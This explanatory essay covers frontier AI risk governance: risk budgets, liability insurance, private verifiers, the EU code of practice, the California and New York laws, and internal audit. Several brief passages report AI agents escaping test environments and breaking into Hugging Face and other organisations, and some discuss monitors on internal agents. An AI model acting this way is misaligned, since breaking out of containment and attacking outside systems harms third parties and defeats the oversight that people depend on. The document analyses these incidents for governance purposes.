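| | Coding tool | Biology assistant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
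| Risk left without trading | 20 units | 20 units | 40 units |
| Cost of safeguards without trading | $2 million | $20 million | $22 million |
| Risk left after the trade | 10 units | 30 units | 40 units |
| Cost of safeguards after the trade | $3 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| Payment for the 10 units | Receives $4 million | Pays $4 million | None |

Both teams gain, and the company gets the same total safety for $9 million less because it buys the safeguards where they are cheapest. Nobody at headquarters has to know what each safeguard costs. The board could use some of the saving to lower the limit, making the company safer than it would be without trading.

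### Why the units are hard to trust

This arrangement depends on the estimates of risk. To confirm from experience alone that a launch has a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe, the company would need about 150,000 similar launches without one. Without that evidence it has to rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. If one expert puts the risk of a launch at 1 in 100,000, it uses 10 units. If another puts it at 1 in 1,000, it uses 1,000 units, ten times the year's budget. Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of losing control of AI within a year would come to 40,000 units, though it is not about any one company.

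Teams also gain by understating their risk, and trading makes this worse. Suppose five launches carry 20 units of risk each, but one team claims its launch carries only 5 and sells the other 15. The buyer now runs 15 extra units of real risk, while the seller's launch is no safer. The company's true total rises from 100 units to 115, although its accounts still show 100. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that underestimates its risk by mistake will also think it has units to spare. Cassini's managers could check a claim about mass with a scale, but an AI company has no similar way to check a claim about a one-in-a-million chance.

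A Google team that exceeds its error budget can stop launching until its service is reliable enough again. An AI company may not survive a catastrophe, and staying under budget afterwards would not undo the harm. A released model also remains dangerous after the year ends, so next year's budget has to cover old models as well as new ones.

A prediction market could not fill the gap in the estimates, because nobody can count on collecting the winnings from a bet on disaster. Suppose a trader believes there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe but only a 10% chance of receiving the winnings if it happens. A contract that promises $1 in the event of a catastrophe is worth half a cent to that trader. If everyone thinks the same way, the market price will imply a risk of 0.5%, a tenth of what the traders believe.

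Budgets for failures that a company can count would be more practical. For example, a lab could allow each team 43 minutes a month in which its agents run without working monitors, and set a budget of zero for break-ins at other companies. At Anthropic, where the filters on contractors' platforms were off for eleven months, the company would have exceeded a similar limit for filters within the first hour. But the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the recorded time without filters might have stayed at zero. Somebody also has to check that the logging works.

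### Who sets the limit and who polices it

At Google, the product managers who want to launch also set the reliability target, and a team that struggles to launch can ask to loosen it. This is tolerable because a mistake soon shows up in complaints and lost sales. Google can also estimate what more reliability is worth. For a service with $1 million in revenue, going from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in about $900. An AI company cannot work out the right limit on catastrophic risk this way, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are neither its customers nor its staff. The limit should therefore come from the board of directors or from the law.

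The company would also need someone outside the launch teams to approve each estimate before a team could use or sell its units. That person must be able to refuse an estimate and block a launch that exceeds its allowance, so the job resembles that of a responsible officer. Internal audit could check the monitors and compare earlier estimates with what later went wrong.

The chief executive would still have influence in a market, because teams buy units with company money. A chief executive who wants the flagship model out quickly can give its team enough to buy everyone else's allowance. That would be acceptable if the estimates were right, but otherwise it would concentrate risk in the model the company least wants to delay.

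Managers kept the power to intervene both at BP and on Cassini. On Cassini they could stop a bad trade, while at BP the limit depended on how much cost the company would tolerate. An AI company could let its officer stop trades but let only the board raise the limit, and the board should have to record its reasons for doing so.

### Whether the company wants the safety it is buying

Trading finds the cheapest way to satisfy a rule, which helps only if satisfying the rule reduces the danger. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers when companies make this kind of efficient choice in the group's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. He starts from a model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, such as speed or revenue, for safety.

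The model fits a developer who shares the safety advocate's worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a careless competitor is a year behind. Such a company will choose the safeguards that remove the most risk for their cost. Researchers can help by making safeguards cheaper, and evidence that a risk is serious can persuade the company to spend more. The model can also fit a less worried company if well-informed employees choose which safeguards to ask for and bargain for them, for instance by threatening to leave.

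It does not fit a company that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. That company will choose whatever reassures them at the lowest cost, which may do little about the danger. A risk budget could make this easier, because a team short of units could look for an assessor who would estimate a lower risk instead of buying a safeguard.

Shlegeris also doubts that a legal limit on the yearly chance of an AI takeover would solve the problem. Shlegeris expects companies to impose a risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed such figures would take much more drastic action. If a company reported a risk below a legal limit, Shlegeris would therefore be more inclined to doubt the company's estimate than the limit.

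When a company is under pressure but not convinced, Shlegeris suggests pushing for particular measures and judging them partly by how easily outsiders can verify them and whether they would work reasonably well at a company that is not sincerely trying. One example is a rule that every internal agent must run under a working monitor. This rule is less efficient than trading, since some teams will have to give up a lot for a small reduction in risk, but an inspector can test whether the monitor is on.

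## Insurance, liability and private verifiers

A company that sets its own risk budget can also loosen it. Outsiders can penalize risk-taking in ways the chief executive does not control. Courts can make the company pay for harm, insurers can charge a careless company higher premiums, and private verifiers can withhold a certificate the company needs.

### How much a company can lose

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer under tort law, which covers compensation for harm. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody there cares about the victims, but it cannot pay more than it has.

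Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone above that figure, so a pandemic that someone started with a model's help could cost this much. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, and other people bear at least 85% of the expected cost.

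Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk at a cost of $3 billion. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But it would save the company at most $750 million, so a company that thought only about lawsuits would not buy it. The real gap is probably wider, because victims have to prove their case and a large enough catastrophe could leave no working courts.

One way to narrow the gap is to charge companies for near misses. Trout and Koyejo's report mentions a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to expand punitive damages, so that a company whose model nearly caused a catastrophe would pay for the risk it took. Under this rule, a court could have considered both the damage OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in and what else they might have attacked.

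Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court might order. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tested whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups might go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed to raise the money from investors. Trout had previously argued that being judgment-proof was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to find little support for this among the major developers. Trout also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

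This is consistent with the example above, because the biggest companies have enough to lose for a $20 billion accident, but not for the $10 trillion one in that example.

Trout puts more weight on other reasons for carelessness. Customers reward a company for fixing everyday errors, but they barely notice whether it has reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe. Competitors can copy safety research without paying for it. One company's accident could also ruin the reputation of the whole industry, so each company bears only part of the harm its recklessness causes. Finally, the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

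### What an insurer can change

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for an accident, an effect economists call moral hazard. To make the company safer overall, the insurer has to reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

An insurer's most obvious tool is the price. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. Insurers told Trout that they might charge AI developers 6% to 10% of the amount insured per year for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, cover of $300 million would cost $30 million a year, and a 40% discount would save $12 million. The saving could pay for a good testing team, but it would not persuade a chief executive to delay a model that earns billions.

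A policy's conditions may therefore matter more than its price. An insurer could require monitors on every internal agent and refuse to pay if the company had left them off. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a clause like this would have given OpenAI's finance department a reason to ask about the missing monitors.

Insurers can also inspect what they cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly visit the US power plants it insures. Insurers usually rely on records of past losses, but these soon become outdated for AI because the models keep changing. Trout and colleagues suggest having testers attack a system to find out how badly it can fail, and running it under normal conditions to see how often it fails.

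An insurer's strongest tool is to refuse cover, but this works only if the company needs it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover and major construction projects stopped, because the banks financing them required insurance. No AI lab currently needs catastrophe insurance to release a model.

### When insurance makes companies safer

The evidence from other industries is mixed. In one study that Trout cites, US drivers who chose to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Pollution insurance seems to reduce disasters such as oil spills, but it sometimes makes routine pollution worse. Insurers that cover directors and officers against lawsuits often do little to prevent misconduct, so a lab's board is unlikely to get much supervision from such an insurer.

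A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who hide damaging information after a breach. Under the usual negligence rule, a company pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, which in practice often means less careful than its competitors. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore save money by keeping everyone's standards low. For these reasons, Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

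Trout concludes that insurance works best when a specialised insurer with little competition covers catastrophic risks at a few large companies. An insurer has little reason to send an engineer over a $50,000 policy, and if it has many competitors, they may copy its research or undercut its prices.

The law Trout recommends would require only the leading developers to buy insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. It would bar them from using a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. A broader law that required every AI business to have $100 million of cover and allowed captives would change little, because the largest companies would insure themselves.

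Even $2 billion of cover does not fill the gap that liability leaves. The table shows what each party can expect to lose from a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening:

| Size of the disaster | Expected cost to society | Most that a $1.5 trillion company can expect to lose without insurance | Most that an insurer can expect to lose on a $2 billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $2 million |
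| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 million |

The insurer has far less at stake than the company, but it employs people to think about disasters, while the company's managers are busy competing. Trout also expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of larger ones if the two have similar causes. This is plausible when a small incident could have become a large one, as with an agent that escapes its test environment, but less convincing for dangers that have no smaller-scale warning signs.

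Insurers would also have to estimate the risk, as a company would for an internal risk budget. Trout found that insurers price known dangers, including nuclear accidents, fairly well, but were unprepared for the 2001 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from an insurance requirement, though it did not fund the study.

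### Mutual insurers and catastrophe bonds

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. If the leading labs formed one, each would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to object to a careless member. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no member would fund alone.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure, and a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A company must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect its premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. OpenAI's directors found it much harder to remove their chief executive.

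American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, already covered operators before the accident. Trout takes this as some evidence that mutuals are better at policing a whole industry. But the operators formed their mutual only after a disaster, and a regulator could revoke a plant's licence.

An AI mutual would also have very few members, all competing with each other, and they might agree to underestimate the risk. Trout would require the insurer to have a high credit rating, which would be harder to keep if it charged too little. To encourage the labs to cooperate, the government could threaten to make ordinary insurers form a joint pool, which would charge the labs more.

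Investors in a catastrophe bond put money, say $1 billion, into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified catastrophe happens, the trust uses some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin point out in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that such bonds can pay out quickly after a disaster, although the event that triggers payment may not match the actual losses.

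The interest rate could also show how dangerous investors think AI is. If they put the chance of losing the whole $1 billion at 2% a year, they will want at least $20 million a year in extra interest. But outsiders know much less than the labs do, so somebody would still have to inspect the models before investors could price the bond sensibly. The interest rate also would not reflect the very worst outcomes, because money might be worthless after them. The price of a bet on disaster has the same problem.

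These bonds are expensive because investors must put up all the money in advance. They provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

For still larger losses, Trout and Koyejo take the US nuclear industry's arrangement as a model. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the plant operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A similar scheme for AI could compensate more victims, but taxpayers would carry the largest risks. The government could ask for security measures and premiums in return.

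### What AI companies can buy in 2026

The insurance on sale would cover only a tiny part of the possible losses. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re sells a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That is about 0.003% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

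In its share-sale filing, Anthropic similarly warns that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could bear one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. Three providers account for more than 80% of the market for business access to AI models, so a mistake by one of them could affect many businesses.

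Many businesses still have some cover for AI risks through older policies that do not mention AI, but insurers are adding exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that these exclusions will spread to the policies that protect directors and officers. If that happens, directors who approve a dangerous release could face greater personal financial losses.

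A few of the new AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models. Small policies may still be useful, because insurers often test a system before covering it and the result can give a customer or regulator some reassurance. In their report, Trout and Koyejo consider cover in the billions achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

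### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

Private verifiers could inspect developers without insuring them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one and submit to a yearly audit. If it passed, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer under tort law.

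A developer would lose the protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people online. This design would therefore not have protected OpenAI from liability when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

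Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. If a criminal uses the telephone to defraud people, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. Ball also objects that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to come before them. Another of Ball's objections is that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims.

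The comparison is imperfect because a telephone company does not normally listen to calls, whereas AI companies already scan requests and block dangerous ones, so they are better able to prevent misuse. Ball's full protection would also remove much of the financial pressure that liability does provide. If the $10 trillion disaster in the example came from a customer's misuse, a certified company's expected loss from lawsuits would fall from as much as $1.5 billion to almost nothing. Ball suggests that the protection could weaken or disappear when damage exceeds a threshold such as $500 million, which would help.

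The design also has to stop developers from choosing the most lenient private body. Suppose companies A and B both use a lax body, and a model from B causes serious harm. The commission could revoke the body's licence, and A would lose its protection too. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a body with careless clients. But if several major companies used the same body, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence and expose them all to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt penalty and intends it only for serious misconduct.

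### An industry-run regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under government supervision. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a similar body for AI, which could require expert attacks on every model before release.

Each lab would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency would have to approve. The labs would fund the body, so it could offer higher salaries than a government agency can. Their research and safety staff could join the committees that write the audit rules.

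With one body for the whole industry, a lab could not choose a more lenient one. Common rules would also prevent careless labs from taking customers from careful ones by spending less time on testing. Ball's bodies would compete, which might produce better tests and would make it easier to replace a bad body. But membership would be voluntary, and the companies most in need of inspection might decide to do without the legal protection.

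The industry-run body has a more obvious problem with independence, since the labs would sit on its board and their staff would help write its rules. Mark accepts that the labs might capture it, but argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would at least be public. Without a supervising agency that can reject its rules, the body would have little reason to make them strict. In September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

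### What the states have passed

California has gone furthest towards private verification. Its bill SB 813 began in 2025 with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Under the June 2026 version, described in EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, a state commission would write voluntary standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September, along with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

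Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that SB 813 lets the state give special recognition to Independent Verification Organizations. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register from January 2029. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. Having one can help a company limit its liability, but it doesn't give the full protection from misuse suits that Ball proposed.

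On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether verifiers should work inside the leading AI companies, and whether California should define what counts as an adequate audit. Without such a definition, one registered auditor could examine a model much more thoroughly than another.

Virginia has only ordered a study. In April, Fathom (2026) announced that the state's technology commission would consider a voluntary scheme. Companies that passed would get a seal of approval and evidence they could use in court. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper.

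### Verifiers paid by the companies they judge

A verifier that refuses to certify a company may lose it as a customer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has acknowledged that evaluators' contracts with AI companies can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The threat of losing a licence after a disaster may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from one lab, and approving an unsafe model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would make the verifier lose its licence. Even if the licence is worth $500 million in future business, the expected penalty is only $500,000, a tenth of one year's fee. If government inspectors repeat some of the tests and have a 20% chance of catching the verifier, the expected penalty rises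 to $100 million. Regular checks on verifiers, which Ball also proposes, are therefore likely to matter more than punishment after an accident.

California's rules deal mainly with personal and financial ties. Auditors may not judge their own earlier work, have interests that could impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* adds that a company cannot hire its auditor for 12 months after an audit. Milad Pira, an assistant professor quoted there, says independence depends on "whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences", not on who pays. But under these rules, an auditor who tells the truth could still lose next year's contract.

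Ball suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. This would reduce another source of bias but also exclude some of the people who know most about the models.

A more direct remedy is to take the choice of verifier away from management. Anthropic already lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A state could go further by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a fee on all developers. A lab could then complain about a strict verifier but could not replace it. However, the state would need enough expertise to choose well, and private verification was meant partly to avoid that need.

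A regulator could also make verifiers deposit money that they would lose if they ignored a serious problem. Insurers already pay when they misjudge a customer's risk, so they have a reason to reject weak audits. However, their premiums come from the companies they judge, and when they compete hard for business they may lower their standards as well as their prices.

The nuclear institute shows that a body can depend on its members for money and still be strict with them. Its members knew that another accident could hurt them all, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored the institute's advice. California has not given its verifiers that kind of support, so a lab that fails a voluntary audit there can still release the model.

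## A combined design in law: the EU code of practice and US state rules

Governments can tell a company how to organise its safety decisions, or make it publish how it makes them. The European Union has published a model structure that combines a board committee, an officer and an auditor, and a company can adopt it as evidence that it complies with EU law. California and New York leave the structure to each company but can fine one that breaks its own published rules.

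### The EU code's four roles

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable AI models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security. The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) describes one way to do this. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

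Commitment 8 of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The table applies these roles to an invented lab.

| Role | Who has it in the example | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A safety committee of non-executive directors | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk |
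| Ownership | The head of research for training and internal use, the head of product for releases | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | The chief risk officer | Assess risks, help the owners and check their work |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit | Tell the committee whether the whole process is adequate |

The last three roles closely match the three lines. A company may allocate the work differently, but the code presumes an allocation is adequate if it meets certain conditions. The risk owners must be executives who run the activities that create the risk, and they delegate parts of the job to managers below them. The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not run any of those activities.

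When Jared Kaplan was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the company could have met that last condition by treating him as a risk owner and assigning the monitoring to someone else.

Suppose the head of research in the example wants to let all staff use a new model, and the chief risk officer objects that the tests were too short. Commitment 8 does not settle whose decision stands, because it gives none of the four roles a veto. The company would have to add its own rule, for instance that the chief risk officer can hold the model back until the committee has heard both sides. Internal audit could later check whether the committee heard the whole objection.

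The company must also give these people suitable resources, which the code lists as staff, money, information and computing power.

The code leaves companies considerable discretion. It includes internal auditors only "if available", and qualifies many of its conditions with "as appropriate". In a small company, a single director can do the committee's job. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a fuller starting text for a hypothetical developer, including a section on who is responsible for what.

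### What signing means, and who enforces it

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show that it complies with the Act by suitable means other than the code. A signatory with no internal auditor has therefore not automatically broken the law, though it may have to explain to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, who gives its directors assurance.

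The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The European Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

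The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mondaq's list of topics does not include who holds which role inside a company, so Commitment 8 has apparently not been tested publicly.

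In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Early in December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

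Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to models a company is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official said they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If courts uphold that view, companies will have a reason to give the four roles authority over internal tests, though the AI Office could intervene only after an escape.

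### What California and New York make companies publish

The main duties in California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how it reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, how it uses outside assessors, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework.

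That last item is the law's main requirement on internal structure, and it is one line long. It does not require an officer, a board committee or an auditor. A company could comply by briefly describing a weak arrangement, as long as the description was accurate and the company followed it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments align it with California's law. According to Davis Polk, both states require large developers to publish details about their internal governance, among other things.

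| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Internal governance | The company must publish its practices | The company must publish its practices |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

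Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* confirms that the California penalty covers a company's failure to follow its own framework, and that only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's penalties were originally ten times higher. New York did keep a provision that California lacks, a new state office with the authority to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Depending on how far that authority extends, the office might eventually specify what a useful description of internal governance must contain.

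### Do penalties make companies promise less?

If a state can fine a company for breaking its promises, the company's lawyers have a reason to want it to make fewer. OpenAI is a good test of this because it has one safety framework from before SB 53 and another that it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. It published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, and still calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

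| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |
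| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered in some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
| A model at the most dangerous level | Development stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy it if the remaining risk is too high |
| Outside experts | Help with evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. That is fair for the last three rows, which include the promise to stop developing a model that is too dangerous, the one most likely to cost OpenAI money. But in the first two rows, the newer document promises more. California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had to use a much lower threshold than the one in its older document. OpenAI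 seems to have promised more where the rules fixed the content and less where OpenAI could choose it.

It is harder to show that fear of penalties caused this. A fine of $1 million is tiny for OpenAI. Even if the company thought it had a one in ten chance of breaking a particular promise, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000. Its lawyers might worry more about a public lawsuit or the much larger European fines. That worry would be plausible, since some critics have already claimed that OpenAI broke California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. There is also an innocent explanation. A document written for regulators has to use their definitions, and OpenAI may not have wanted to rewrite its internal rules to fit.

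Anthropic has also separated the two functions. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers who considered both for a scoring project chose the policy because they found it more comprehensive. Each of the two companies now has a shorter document for legal compliance and a fuller one for its own use, though two cases are too few to show a general pattern.

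The fuller documents keep some legal force because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it was not, California might still have a case. A simpler approach would be to set minimum promises in law, so that a company could not avoid a penalty by leaving out the difficult ones.

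The newer framework is also brief about who is responsible. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and the details of how OpenAI decides on deployment are in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not name a risk owner, a monitoring executive or an internal auditor. It may have told the AI Office more, since the published document is a summary of its European framework. Still, the directors of an Irish subsidiary are in a weak position to oversee research in California, and the parent company can presumably replace them.

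OpenAI's legal department manages changes to this framework and presents the important ones to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". Anthropic's board, by contrast, must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, based on recent and pending state laws. By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, so the final veto would lie outside the company. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR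 Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reach furthest into companies by placing government evaluators inside them. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

### What twelve companies had written down

Laws that enforce a company's own framework depend on what the framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the framework met it in exemplary detail. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores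 for consistency.

The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic did best with 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%. A company that copied the best provision on each governance point from the other frameworks would have scored 75%. The gap between that figure and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Yet governance is probably the easiest part to improve, because steps such as appointing an auditor do not require solving a research problem first.

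Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer because of its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related job without describing it in detail, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Some companies may have auditors they do not mention, while xAI released its model Grok 4 without the test report that its framework had led readers to expect. The criteria also assume that officers and auditors are worth having, so the scores cannot show that they make a company safer. Stelling and colleagues disclose that they work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and finished before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance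 Framework.

### The case for internal audit

Most AI companies already pay outsiders to test their models, but these tests rarely cover the company itself. Internal auditors would, and Schuett thinks they could find safety practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and be a contact point for whistleblowers. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud. As with risk officers in banks, part of this link may exist because careful companies are more likely to have good auditors.

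Audits also have drawbacks. They take up the time of people who are building or testing models. Senior managers may capture the auditors, for instance by influencing their budgets or promotions, and the directors would then get false reassurance from a department they trusted. The benefits also depend on auditors who can recognise bad practice, which at an AI lab requires an understanding of both auditing and frontier models. The lab will want many of the same people for its research.

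Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the practical choices, partly to help companies carry out Commitment 8. They distinguish three kinds of audit:

| What the auditors examine | Example of a question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its filters still block dangerous requests? | Fast | High |
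| The systems around it | Do monitors run everywhere that staff use the model? | More slowly | Medium |
| The company's governance | Can anyone override a decision to hold a model back? | Slowest | Low |

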